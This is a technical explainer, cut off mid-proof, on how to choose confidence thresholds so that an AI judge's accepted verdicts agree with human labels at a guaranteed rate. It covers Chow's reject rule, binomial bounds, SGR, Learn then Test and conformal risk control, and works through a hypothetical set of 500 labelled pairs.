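# Selective AI evaluation with statistical guarantees of human agreement

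## AI judges, human agreement and the option to abstain

An AI judge is a large language model that evaluates the outputs of other models. In the most common set-up, it receives a question and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use AI judges to compare versions of a chatbot, rank models on leaderboards and produce preference data for training new models. They do this mainly because paying people to read a million pairs of answers would be too expensive.

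Human preferences are still the standard for evaluating AI judges. A human preference label records which of two answers a person preferred or, when several people read the same pair, usually which answer the majority preferred. Developers test a judge by running it on labeled pairs and calculating its agreement rate, the share of pairs on which its verdict matches the label. In this literature, an "error" is any disagreement with the human label, even if the judge's verdict is better supported.

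An agreement rate averages over easy and hard cases, on which agreement can differ widely. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build 3D scenes, compared several judges with panels of three human reviewers. The best judge, GPT-5.6-terra, matched the human majority on 83.0% of 147 pairs, but on only 68.6% of the close pairs, where the two scenes' average scores differed by less than 10 points. The published percentages imply 70 close pairs, so the judge must have matched the majority on about 96% of the other 77. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a similar pattern for GPT-5 on pairs of answers that it had scored as ties when it rated each answer separately. Its accuracy in direct comparison rose from 66.3% where the two answers differed little in quality to 94.1% where they differed a lot, though accuracy was measured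 against a stored reference score and not a human vote.

A user who knows only that a judge agrees with people 83% of the time can't tell whether a particular verdict is nearly certain or close to a guess. This matters a great deal when somebody acts on single verdicts, for instance by keeping or discarding a training example, though it may not matter much when ranking models over thousands of pairs.

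One remedy is to let the judge abstain. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), the system accepts an AI judge's verdict on a pair of answers only if a measure of the judge's confidence is high enough. Otherwise, the pair goes to a human or a stronger judge, or is dropped from the evaluation. Abstaining can help. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested the majority vote of 17 AI judges on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbot answers. The majority vote disagreed with users on 34.3% of the pairs. When the pairs were ranked by a risk score computed from the judges' behaviour alone, the vote disagreed with users on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk. This is a large improvement, but still nearly one in five. The risk score only ranks the pairs, so it could not have told anyone what the disagreement rate would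 be.

### Why raw confidence is not enough

A confidence score is a number computed for each case that should be higher when the judge is more likely to agree with humans. A developer can take it from the probability that the model assigns to the token naming its preferred answer, or can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The developer can also run the model on the same pair several times, with varied prompts or random sampling, and use the share of runs that give the same verdict. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) compared all three methods in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

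If these scores were accurate probabilities of agreement, users would not need human labels to decide which verdicts to accept. A user who tolerates 10% disagreement could accept every verdict scoring 0.90 or more.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested that rule in *SCOPE* with four open-weight judges (three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-70B). They used token probability as the confidence score and accepted verdicts at 0.90 and above. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with human preference votes, 18% to 25% of the accepted verdicts disagreed with the human label, roughly twice the rate the user had allowed. The rule accepted 81% to 95% of all verdicts, and for the smallest judge it lowered the error rate only from 26.9% to 25.1%. The judges were overconfident and gave scores above 0.90 to many verdicts that deserved much lower ones.

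These are models from 2024, and one might hope that newer ones have grown out of it. They have done so only in part. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, asked GPT-6 Astra to give label probabilities with its verdicts. Depending on the benchmark, 25–41% of its wrong verdicts on preference pairs carried a confidence of 0.9 or more, and a cut-off at 0.9 would let every one of those through. (Most of the labels there came with the benchmarks and weren't fresh human votes. The figure is also a share of the errors, so it does not give the error rate among confident verdicts.)

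By contrast, Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the stated confidence of recent flagship models matches their accuracy considerably better when the prompt warns against overconfidence and asks the model to argue both sides first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points on a set of fact-checking tasks. Hsiao studied verdicts on single answers, so the gain may not fully carry over to comparisons between pairs of answers. A small average gap also does not bound the error rate above any particular confidence cut-off.

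The raw scores lack calibration. A judge's scores are calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts with a score of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Afrin and Shihab (2026) stress in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that calibration depends on both the judge and the distribution of cases. For example, Badshah and colleagues found that with a cut-off of 0.90, the accepted verdicts of Llama-3.1-70B had an error rate of 18.4% on MT-Bench and 14.5% on Chatbot Arena. The rate was only 9.4% on RewardBench, a third collection of preference pairs, so the rule would have seemed sound if tested only there.

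Afrin and Shihab prove that no procedure can guarantee calibrated scores in a new domain using only labels from an old domain and unlabelled cases from the new one, unless one assumes something about how correctness in the new domain depends on the cases and scores. Without such an assumption, a guarantee requires some human labels from the new domain.

A user can set a cut-off without calibrated scores, as long as the judge's better verdicts get higher scores than its worse ones. If such a judge reports 0.99 where it should report 0.85, the user can raise the cut-off until the accepted verdicts are good enough, using human labels to find the right level.

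### The quantities involved

The confidence score on case x is c(x). The system accepts a verdict if c(x) ≥ λ, where λ is the threshold, and abstains otherwise. Three quantities describe the effect of a given threshold.

- Coverage is the share of all cases on which the judge gives a verdict, P(c(x) ≥ λ).
- The accepted error rate is the share of accepted verdicts that disagree with the human label, P(verdict ≠ label | c(x) ≥ λ). Papers call it selective risk or, loosely, false discovery rate.
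- The joint error rate is the share of all cases, abstentions included, that are both accepted and wrong, P(verdict ≠ label and c(x) ≥ λ). It equals the accepted error rate times coverage.

The joint error rate and the accepted error rate are easy to confuse, and confusing them can make an unreliable judge look reliable. A judge that gives verdicts on only 10% of cases has a joint error rate of at most 10%, even if every verdict is wrong. Someone who wants to rely on the verdicts needs the accepted error rate, which is the share of those verdicts that are wrong.

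The user sets two numbers. The target error rate, α, is the highest error rate the user allows among accepted verdicts. The target agreement rate with humans is therefore 1 − α, or at least 90% when α = 0.10. The failure probability, δ, is the allowed chance of choosing a threshold that misses this target, which can happen because the user chooses the threshold from a limited sample of labelled cases. If many teams each drew their own sample and applied the same method with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, in the long run at least 90% of them should end up with a threshold whose true error rate on accepted verdicts is 10% or less. The other teams may miss the target, and they would get no warning that they had.

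That sample is the calibration set, which consists of human-labelled cases used only to choose the threshold. "Calibration" here refers to choosing the threshold, not to converting the scores into accurate probabilities.

Users can learn about future cases from the calibration set only if the two are similar, and the methods require a precise form of similarity. Cases are independent draws from one source if each comes from the same distribution and none carries information about another. Ten pairs built from a single question are usually not independent, because a judge that misreads the question may get all ten wrong. Cases are exchangeable if their joint distribution does not depend on their order, which means that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases are not always independent. Suppose a user shuffles 2,000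 labelled pairs, then uses the first 1,000 for calibration and the rest for testing. Given the pool, the halves are not independent, because a hard pair in one half cannot also be in the other. The pairs are still exchangeable, because every ordering was equally likely. Neither property holds if the calibration pairs come from casual chat and the user then applies the judge to computer code.

### Five hundred labelled pairs

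In a hypothetical example, a team is choosing a confidence threshold for accepting its AI judge's verdicts. It has 500 pairs of answers with human labels, drawn independently from the same source as the cases it wants to evaluate later. It runs the judge on each pair and records the verdict and a confidence score between 0.5 and 1. For each of five possible thresholds, it then counts how many verdicts it would accept and how many of those disagree with the human label.

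| Threshold λ | Accepted verdicts | Wrong verdicts among them | Coverage | Accepted error rate | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 12% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 8 | 30% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 240 | 19 | 48% | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| 0.70 | 330 | 36 | 66% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.50 | 500 | 110 | 100% | 22.0% | 22.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, for example, coverage is 240/500 = 48%, the accepted error rate is 19/240 = 7.9%, and the joint error rate is 19/500 = 3.8%, which is also 7.9% × 48%. The rows are cumulative, so the 240 verdicts accepted at 0.80 include the 150 accepted at 0.90. The other 90 verdicts contain 11 errors, an error rate of 12.2%, compared with 7.9% for all 240.

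This judge is not overconfident. It is right in 88% of verdicts with scores from 0.80 up to 0.90, and in 92% of those with scores from 0.90 up to 0.95. Any problems described below are therefore not caused by bad scores.

Suppose the team sets α = 0.10 for the accepted error rate and wants as many verdicts as it can get. The obvious rule is to take the lowest threshold at which the observed accepted error rate is below 10%. At 0.70 the rate is 10.9%, which is too high, and at 0.80 it is 7.9%. The rule picks 0.80, and the team expects the judge to handle 48% of future cases with at least 90% agreement. (Had the team looked at the joint error rate by mistake, it would have settled on 0.70.)

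The 7.9% error rate describes these 240 verdicts, but the target applies to all future accepted verdicts. A different sample of 500 pairs from the same source could have given a different count. If the true error rate at a threshold of 0.80 were exactly 10%, 240 accepted verdicts would contain 24 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6, and a count of 19 or fewer would occur about one time in six. Such a count would be only slightly rarer if the true rate were slightly above 10%. So 19 errors are about what we would expect if the threshold comfortably meets the target, but they could also plausibly occur if it narrowly misses.

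The selection rule makes this worse because it tests several thresholds and takes the lowest that passes, and a threshold that is too low can pass by chance. Suppose the true accepted error rate at 0.70 is 10.9%, the same as the observed rate, so 0.70 misses the target. The rule would still accept 0.70 whenever the 330 verdicts contained 32 or fewer errors instead of 36, which happens in about 27% of such calibration sets. A team whose set passed this way would see 66% coverage and no sign of a problem in its data.

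With a fine grid of thresholds instead of five, the rule tends to lower the threshold until the observed rate is just under 10%. The true rate is then about as likely to be above the target as below it, and Jung and colleagues found frequent misses when they ran this rule on real preference data. More labels reduce the error but don't remove it, because as the estimates become more precise, the rule moves closer to the limit. A safe rule must require a gap between the observed rate and α that is wide enough to account for the number of accepted verdicts and the number of thresholds the team has looked at.

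## From the reject option to a guaranteed error rate, 1957 to 2017

The oldest theory of abstaining assumed that the chance of error on every case was known. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, wanted a machine that reads printed characters to be able to refuse doubtful ones. Later work calls this the reject option. Chow assigned a cost to each kind of outcome (error, refusal, correct reading) and assumed that the designer already had adequate statistics of the signal and the noise.

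### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a refusal has a loss of c, and a correct answer has no loss. If the classifier's best answer on case x is wrong with probability r(x), answering has an expected loss of r(x), while refusing has a loss of c. The classifier should therefore refuse whenever r(x) > c. No other rule has a lower average loss, because this one picks the option with the lower expected loss in every case.

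Only the ratio of the cost of abstaining to the cost of an error matters. If a wrong verdict from an AI judge did $5 of damage and a human label cost 50 cents, c would be 0.1, and the judge should abstain whenever its chance of error exceeded 10%. With two possible answers, the more likely one has at most a 50% chance of being wrong, so the judge should never abstain if c is above 0.5.

The rule does not need precise probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier needs to know only whether its answer has a probability above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

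Chow added a second result in 1970, which *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. Start with a cut-off on r(x) so strict that the classifier refuses everything, and relax it a little at a time. The cases that come in as the cut-off passes s all have an error probability of about s, so they raise the joint error rate by s times their share of all cases. If R(s) is the share of cases refused at cut-off s, adding up these contributions gives the joint error rate at cut-off t:

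E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s)

The minus sign is there because R falls as the cut-off rises. A designer could work out the error rate by counting refusals, without any labelled cases, provided that r(x) is correct.

That proviso is a problem when the rule is applied to an AI judge, because nobody knows the judge's r(x). *SCOPE* showed what happens when a user substitutes the judge's own token probabilities. Before language models, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) had already found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

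### Selective classification

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped the assumption that the designer knows the distribution. They describe a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), in which f produces an answer and g determines whether to accept it. The pair is measured by its coverage and its risk, which for right-or-wrong answers is the accepted error rate. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The five thresholds of the running example give five points on such a curve.

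They call a point on this plane achievable if some learning algorithm reaches at least that coverage and at most that risk with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution of cases. This requirement is much stronger than Chow's, since the algorithm has only a finite sample of labelled cases.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's theorems cover noise-free problems, in which some rule from a known family gets every label right. A classifier can then avoid all errors by answering only when every rule that fits the sample gives the same answer. If the family is finite, the guaranteed coverage approaches 100% as the number of labels grows. For linear classifiers, an infinite family, they constructed a distribution on which any learner that must never err has to refuse every input. These theorems don't apply to AI judges because human preferences are noisy, and two people who read the same pair of answers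 can prefer different ones. The definitions still apply, as does the idea of a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ.

With a limit on the error rate among accepted cases, the user also doesn't have to decide how bad a refusal is relative to an error, for example how many human labels it is worth collecting to avoid one wrong verdict on a leaderboard. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the strategy that maximises coverage under such a limit has the same form as Chow's rule. The system accepts cases whose r(x) is below a cut-off, refuses those above it, and may have to randomise among cases exactly at it.

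The cut-off on individual cases is usually higher than the limit on the average, because very safe cases lower the average enough to allow riskier ones. In the running example, the riskier cases are the 90 lowest-scoring of the 240 verdicts accepted at 0.80. Franc and colleagues also proved that the score only needs to rank cases correctly by r(x).

### The exact binomial bound for one threshold

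The form of the rule is settled, but the user still has to choose the threshold using a limited number of labels. In the easiest case, the user fixes a single threshold λ before looking at any labels. If the judge accepts n calibration verdicts at λ and k of them are wrong, how high could p, the true error rate among accepted verdicts, plausibly be?

The number n is itself a matter of chance, but once it is given, the accepted cases are independent draws from the population of accepted cases. Each is wrong with probability p. The number of errors, K, therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and the chance of seeing k errors or fewer is

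P(K ≤ k; p) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n verdicts are wrong. This chance falls steadily as p rises. If it is tiny for some value of p, then k errors would be a remarkably lucky result at that error rate. The upper bound U is the value of p at which the chance has fallen to exactly δ:

P(K ≤ k; U) = δ

Let p be the true rate. The bound is too low (U < p) only if the observed k is so small that P(K ≤ k; p) < δ. The total probability of all such counts is below δ, because the largest of them also satisfies this inequality. So U is at least p with probability 1 − δ or more, for every possible p. Errors come in whole numbers, so the actual probability that U < p is usually somewhat below δ.

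This kind of limit goes back to *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934), which included charts for reading it off. A computer now finds U by trying values of p.

At the threshold of 0.90 in the running example, the judge makes 8 errors in 150 accepted verdicts, an observed rate of 5.3%. The chance of 8 or fewer errors is 27% if the true rate is 7%, 10% if it is 8.5%, and 3.1% if it is 10%. With δ = 0.10, the upper bound on the true rate is therefore 8.5%. A team that had committed to the 0.90 threshold beforehand could accept it for a target of α = 0.10.

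We can check a threshold without solving for U. The threshold passes if P(K ≤ k; α) ≤ δ, which is true exactly when U ≤ α. This probability, 0.031 here, is the p-value for the hypothesis that the true error rate is at least α.

Looser formulas are easier to compute but give much higher upper limits when labels are scarce. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives one from the exact bound that adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate. For 8 errors in 150, this gives an upper limit of 14.1% instead of 8.5%, and the threshold would fail. Langford also warns against the common shortcut of treating the error rate as normally distributed and adding two standard deviations. When there are no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the shortcut gives an upper limit of 0% however small the sample.

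### Several thresholds on the same labels

Langford's bound requires the user to commit to a classifier and any threshold before seeing the test labels. A team that tries five thresholds on those labels and keeps the most convenient one that passes has broken this condition.

Five thresholds whose true error rates all lie just above the target might each have a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the five tests were independent, at least one would pass in 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of calibration sets. Real thresholds share many of their accepted verdicts, so they tend to pass by luck on the same calibration sets. This makes the figure lower than 41%, but it stays above 10% unless they always pass together.

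The Bonferroni correction divides δ among the tests. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however they overlap. If each of five bounds fails with probability at most 0.02, the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.10. All five then hold with probability at least 0.90, and the team may choose among them in any way, even after studying the errors.

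For the running example, with α = δ = 0.10, the results are:

| Threshold λ | Wrong / accepted | p-value for a true rate of 10% | Upper bound at δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 / 60 | 0.014 | 9.3% |
| 0.90 | 8 / 150 | 0.031 | 10.5% |
| 0.80 | 19 / 240 | 0.17 | 12.3% |
| 0.70 | 36 / 330 | 0.74 | 15.0% |
| 0.50 | 110 / 500 | above 0.999 | 26.1% |

Only the 0.95 threshold passes under the corrected rule, which reduces coverage to 12%, from 48% at the 0.80 threshold that the obvious rule selected. The correction accounts for 18 points of that loss because it rules out 0.90. The other 18 points would be lost even without the correction, since 0.80 would fail as the only threshold tested (its bound at δ = 0.10 is 10.6%).

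The correction makes each test stricter as the number of thresholds grows. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) applied it to a system that accepts an answer to a maths problem only if the proof checker Lean provides enough formal evidence for it. They used 125 combinations of three thresholds, so with δ = 0.05, each combination was tested at level 0.0004. With 151 calibration problems and a limit of 15% error among accepted answers, the corrected test certified no combination in any of 20 random splits of the data.

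They also tried a method that avoids the correction. The user picks the threshold on one set of labelled cases and tests it once, at the full δ, on another. Chance results in the second set can't influence the choice, so δ doesn't need to be divided. This method certified a threshold in 12 of the 20 splits.

It takes labels away from the test, though. If the team in the running example chose 0.90 on half of its pairs and the other half contained 4 errors in 75 accepted verdicts, the same rate as before, the p-value would be 0.12 and the threshold would fail. (Fixed-sequence testing, which came into use for such problems in 2021, often costs less than either method, since it tests thresholds in an order set beforehand and stops at the first failure.)

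### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, put these pieces together for image classifiers. Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate, a failure probability δ and m labelled cases. It looks for the lowest threshold that passes, but tests only a few of the m possible ones:

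1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle case, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Compute the exact binomial upper bound, using δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ.
4. If the bound is below the target, move halfway towards lower thresholds. Otherwise, move halfway towards higher ones.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

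Because the search halves the range each time, it needs only 13 tests for 5,000 labelled cases. Each test therefore gets δ/13, whereas correcting for all 5,000 possible thresholds would leave δ/5,000 for each.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true accepted error rate is no higher than the computed bound at every threshold the search tries, including the last. The algorithm returns that last threshold even if its bound is higher than the target, so a user has to check the bound against the target.

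The published proof has a gap. It applies the binomial bound to each visited threshold as if that threshold had been fixed in advance, then adds up the failure probabilities. But the errors found in the first round determine the second threshold, which is then tested on the same labels that helped choose it.

One can repair this in the usual case, where the possible thresholds are fixed beforehand and the true accepted error rate only rises as the threshold falls. If the search wrongly rejects a good threshold, it moves to higher ones, which are also good. It can therefore accept a bad threshold only if every earlier decision was correct. Those correct decisions follow a single path that doesn't depend on the labels and contains at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ thresholds, so dividing δ by that number is enough to guard against accepting a bad one. This argument fails if the true error rate goes both up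 and down as the threshold falls. Correcting for a whole grid, as Bourigault and colleagues do, works even then.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on three standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and the much larger ImageNet. They used the network's largest output value as the confidence score. They split each validation set into halves of about 5,000 images for CIFAR and 25,000 for ImageNet, then ran SGR on one half and measured the error on the other. They set δ to 0.001, for a confidence of 99.9%. In the top-5 version of the ImageNet task, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses.

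| Task and network | Target error | Guaranteed bound | Error on test half | Coverage on test half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.97% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 9.98% | 9.38% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet top-1, ResNet-50 | 10% | 10.00% | 9.88% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 2.00% | 1.89% | 59.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 6.5% of images when it has to answer every time, so declining to classify a fifth of them cut the error rate to about a seventh of that. The test errors are all below their bounds, which is encouraging, but each task has only one split. The guarantee is meant to fail for at most one in a thousand calibration sets, and these results would look just as good if it failed for one in fifty.

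In NIPS's published reviews of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), one reviewer asked for a comparison with the obvious rule of setting the threshold from the observed error rate, and suspected that 5,000 labels made overfitting unlikely. The paper's results partly support this. On ImageNet, with a target error rate of 10%, SGR stopped at an observed rate of 9.65%, a safety margin of about a third of a percentage point. The margin was larger on CIFAR-100 with a target of 2%, where the system accepted only about 1,000 calibration images and the observed rate had to come down to 1.19%.

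The same reviewer pointed out that some target error rates are impossible to certify, however accurate the classifier is. With 500 labelled cases and δ = 0.001, the bound is 1.8% even if the classifier answers every case and makes no errors, so SGR cannot certify a lower rate.

Researchers still use the method. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), for example, applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra. On the invented set of 500 pairs, the method could do better or worse than the grid of five thresholds, depending on where the errors fall in the ranking. It splits δ = 0.10 across nine tests, which leaves 0.011 for each, so the threshold of 0.95, with its p-value of 0.014, would no longer pass. The search would begin with the 250 most confident verdicts, which would fail because they contain at least 19 errors. It would then try the top 125, which pass only if they contain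 4 errors or fewer. If they passed, the method would certify 25% coverage, about twice what the grid allowed. If they failed, the search would move on to the top 63, which pass with at most 1 error.

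## Learn then test and conformal risk control, 2021 to 2022

The Bonferroni correction and SGR both divide δ among the thresholds they test. Two papers from 2021 showed that a user can often avoid this by testing thresholds in a fixed order, each at the full δ. On the 500 labelled pairs, this raises the certified coverage from 12% to 30%. Conformal risk control, published a year later, gives even higher coverage. However, with the usual loss for an abstaining judge, it limits only the joint error rate, so the accepted error rate can exceed α.

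### Risk-controlling prediction sets

In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that output a set of possible answers instead of a single one, such as all the diagnoses that an MRI scan leaves open. Raising a setting λ makes the sets larger. Larger sets leave out the true diagnosis less often, so the risk never increases as λ rises. The risk is the average loss, and missing a stroke counts as a greater loss than missing something harmless.

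The method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each λ, using the full δ for each one. It starts with the largest sets and shrinks them as long as the bound stays below α.

The method doesn't need to divide δ among the settings it tests. Suppose the true risk equals α at λ\*. Every setting with a risk above α lies below λ\*, so the method can reach one only by passing λ\*. It passes λ\* only if the bound there is below α, the true risk at that point, and the probability of this is at most δ. Other bounds may also be wrong, but they can't lead to choosing a setting with a risk above α unless the bound at λ\* fails too.

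This argument works only if the risk moves in one direction as the threshold rises. Bates and colleagues point out that they would otherwise need bounds that hold at all settings at once. The accepted error rate of an AI judge is not guaranteed to move in one direction. If a judge systematically misreads one type of question and is extremely confident about it, raising the threshold discards many correct verdicts but keeps the wrong ones on those questions, so the accepted error rate goes up.

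### Learn then test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, removed the requirement by treating the choice of a threshold as a problem in hypothesis testing. "Learn" refers to training the model, which is already finished when the method begins. Applied to an AI judge, the testing part goes as follows:

1. The user fixes a finite list of thresholds before looking at the calibration set.
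2. For each threshold, the user states the hypothesis that it misses the target, meaning that its true accepted error rate is above α.
3. The user computes a p-value for each hypothesis from the calibration set.
4. A multiple-testing procedure decides which hypotheses to reject, while keeping the probability of one or more false rejections at or below δ.

Rejecting a hypothesis means approving its threshold. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the p-value is the exact binomial probability P(K ≤ k; α) from the single-threshold test. If the true error rate is above α, this p-value is 0.10 or less in at most 10% of calibration sets, and the same holds for any other level.

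With probability at least 1 − δ, every approved threshold meets the target. The user can pick any of them, and would normally pick the lowest because it accepts the most verdicts. If the procedure approves no threshold, the judge has to abstain on everything.

The argument also applies to losses other than error rates. For losses between 0 and 1, such as the scaled gap between a judge's score and a human's, Angelopoulos and colleagues provide a p-value that is somewhat more conservative than the binomial one.

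### Fixed-sequence testing and its proof

Step 4 leaves the choice of multiple-testing procedure open. The Bonferroni correction would be valid, but Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed-sequence testing, which they took from clinical trial statistics, approves noticeably more thresholds. The user orders the thresholds beforehand, usually from highest to lowest, and tests each in turn at the full δ. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails and approves only those before it.

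In the running example, α and δ are both 0.10. The threshold of 0.95 passes with a p-value of 0.014, and then 0.90 passes with a p-value of 0.031. At 0.80 the p-value is 0.17, so the procedure stops without testing 0.70 or 0.50. The team uses 0.90, which gives 30% coverage and an observed accepted error rate of 5.3%. The same threshold failed under the Bonferroni correction, which required a p-value of at most 0.02.

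It may look as if the team has got several tests for the price of one. The proof shows why it can.

A threshold is bad if its true accepted error rate is above α. If the list contains no bad threshold, the procedure can't approve one. Otherwise, let λ\* be the first bad threshold in the order. λ\* depends on the order and the true error rates, but not on the calibration set. The procedure reaches later thresholds only after approving λ\*, so it can't approve any bad threshold without approving λ\*. Approving λ\* requires a p-value of at most δ there, which happens with probability at most δ because λ\* is bad.

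The guarantee depends on only one test, however long the list is. For the five thresholds that all lie just above the target, fixed-sequence testing lowers the chance of approving a bad one from as much as 41% to at most 10%, because the first must pass before the others are tested.

Angelopoulos and colleagues state that the probability of a false approval equals the probability that λ\* passes its test. It may be lower, because a good threshold earlier in the order can fail by chance and stop the procedure before it reaches λ\*. The guarantee still holds, because it only requires the first probability to be no greater than the second.

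The proof holds however the true error rate changes from one threshold to the next. This is an advantage over risk-controlling prediction sets and the repaired argument for SGR, which needed the true error rate to rise steadily as the threshold falls. If the true error rates were 4%, 12% and 6% at three thresholds, in the order tested, and the target were 10%, the procedure would still approve the second threshold in at most 10% of calibration sets.

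The third threshold meets the target and accepts the most verdicts, but the procedure can approve it only on calibration sets where it wrongly approves the second. This lowers coverage. A confidence score that ranks cases badly therefore leads to more abstentions without weakening the guarantee.

The list has to be fixed beforehand, though. If the team used the 500 scores in its calibration set as thresholds, the list would depend on the sample, and so would the first bad threshold on it. The proof would then no longer apply as it stands. The team can easily avoid this by using round numbers or by taking thresholds from the scores of other, unlabelled cases.

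One could also bound the error rate at every threshold at once, which would make the list and the order unnecessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived such a bound for a related error rate and found it very conservative until the calibration set had on the order of 100,000 cases.

"Learn then Test" applies its method to ImageNet with a classifier that abstains when its confidence is low. The experiment used 1,001 thresholds, 5,000 calibration images, α = 0.15 and δ = 0.10. The Bonferroni correction would have tested each threshold at a level of about 0.0001, while fixed-sequence testing could use 0.10 throughout.

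Another of their experiments shows that the failure rate can reach δ in practice. On CIFAR-10, a system first rejected unfamiliar images and then returned a set of possible classes for each of the rest, with a target for each step. A more elaborate method related to fixed-sequence testing missed its targets in 10% of random splits when δ was 10%.

### Where to start the sequence

Since the procedure stops at the first failure, starting too high can end it before any threshold passes. At very high thresholds, the judge accepts too few verdicts to provide the evidence needed to pass.

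Suppose the team in the running example added a threshold of 0.99 at the top of its list, and the judge accepted 15 verdicts there, all of them correct. If the true error rate were 10%, 15 verdicts would contain no errors with probability 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21. This probability is the p-value, and the threshold fails because it is above 0.10. The procedure then stops without approving any threshold, even though 0.95 and 0.90 would both have passed.

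With α = δ = 0.10, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted verdicts to pass with no errors (0.9²² = 0.098) and at least 38 to pass with one. Starting with a threshold that accepts well over 22 verdicts is therefore wise. At a threshold of 0.95, the judge accepts 60 verdicts, and the test allows up to two errors. If the true error rate at that threshold is 1 in 60, about 92% of samples of 60 verdicts would pass.

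In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. At their target of 15%, a threshold with 25 accepted images can pass with one error but not with two. Strictly speaking, the proof doesn't allow the starting point to depend on the calibration set, as it does when accepted cases are counted there. A developer can avoid this by counting accepted cases among unlabelled pairs, since an AI judge can easily be run on any number of them, and fixing the starting point before looking at the calibration set.

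A user who doesn't know where to start testing can start at several thresholds and split δ among them. With two starting points, each sequence tests at δ/2. Each sequence approves its first bad threshold with probability at most δ/2, so the total probability of approving a bad threshold is still at most δ. If the team started at both 0.99 and 0.90, the first sequence would fail immediately, but the second would approve 0.90, since its p-value of 0.031 is below δ/2 = 0.05.

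When a system has several settings, such as the three thresholds that Bourigault and colleagues combined, the possible combinations have no natural order from safe to risky. Angelopoulos and colleagues propose using one part of the labelled data to find a promising order and the rest to run the tests.

### Conformal risk control

A user might accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for more coverage. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that keeps the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets, at or below α. The method extends conformal prediction, a technique from the late 1990s that produces sets of answers containing the right one with a chosen average frequency.

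The method starts from a loss Lᵢ(λ) for each case i, which must be monotone, meaning here that it never increases as λ rises. For an abstaining judge, the usual loss is 1 if the judge's verdict on case i is accepted at threshold λ and wrong, and 0 otherwise. This loss is monotone because raising the threshold can only turn an accepted verdict into an abstention. Its average over all cases is the joint error rate.

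With n calibration cases and a loss of at most 1, the method chooses the lowest threshold λ̂ that satisfies

(L₁(λ̂) + … + Lₙ(λ̂) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The grid should include a threshold above every possible score, at which the judge always abstains and the loss is zero. The method uses this threshold if no other threshold qualifies.

For the 500 pairs, the sum of the losses is simply the number of accepted verdicts that are wrong:

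| Threshold λ | Accepted and wrong | (Accepted and wrong + 1) / 501 | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 0.80 | 19 | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.70 | 36 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 0.50 | 110 | 22.2% | 22.0% |

With α = 0.10, conformal risk control sets the threshold at 0.70. The judge then gives verdicts on 66% of cases, more than twice the coverage of fixed-sequence testing, but 10.9% of the accepted verdicts in the calibration set are wrong.

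### The proof of conformal risk control

The proof compares the real rule with an imaginary one that also knows the human label of the next case, case n + 1.

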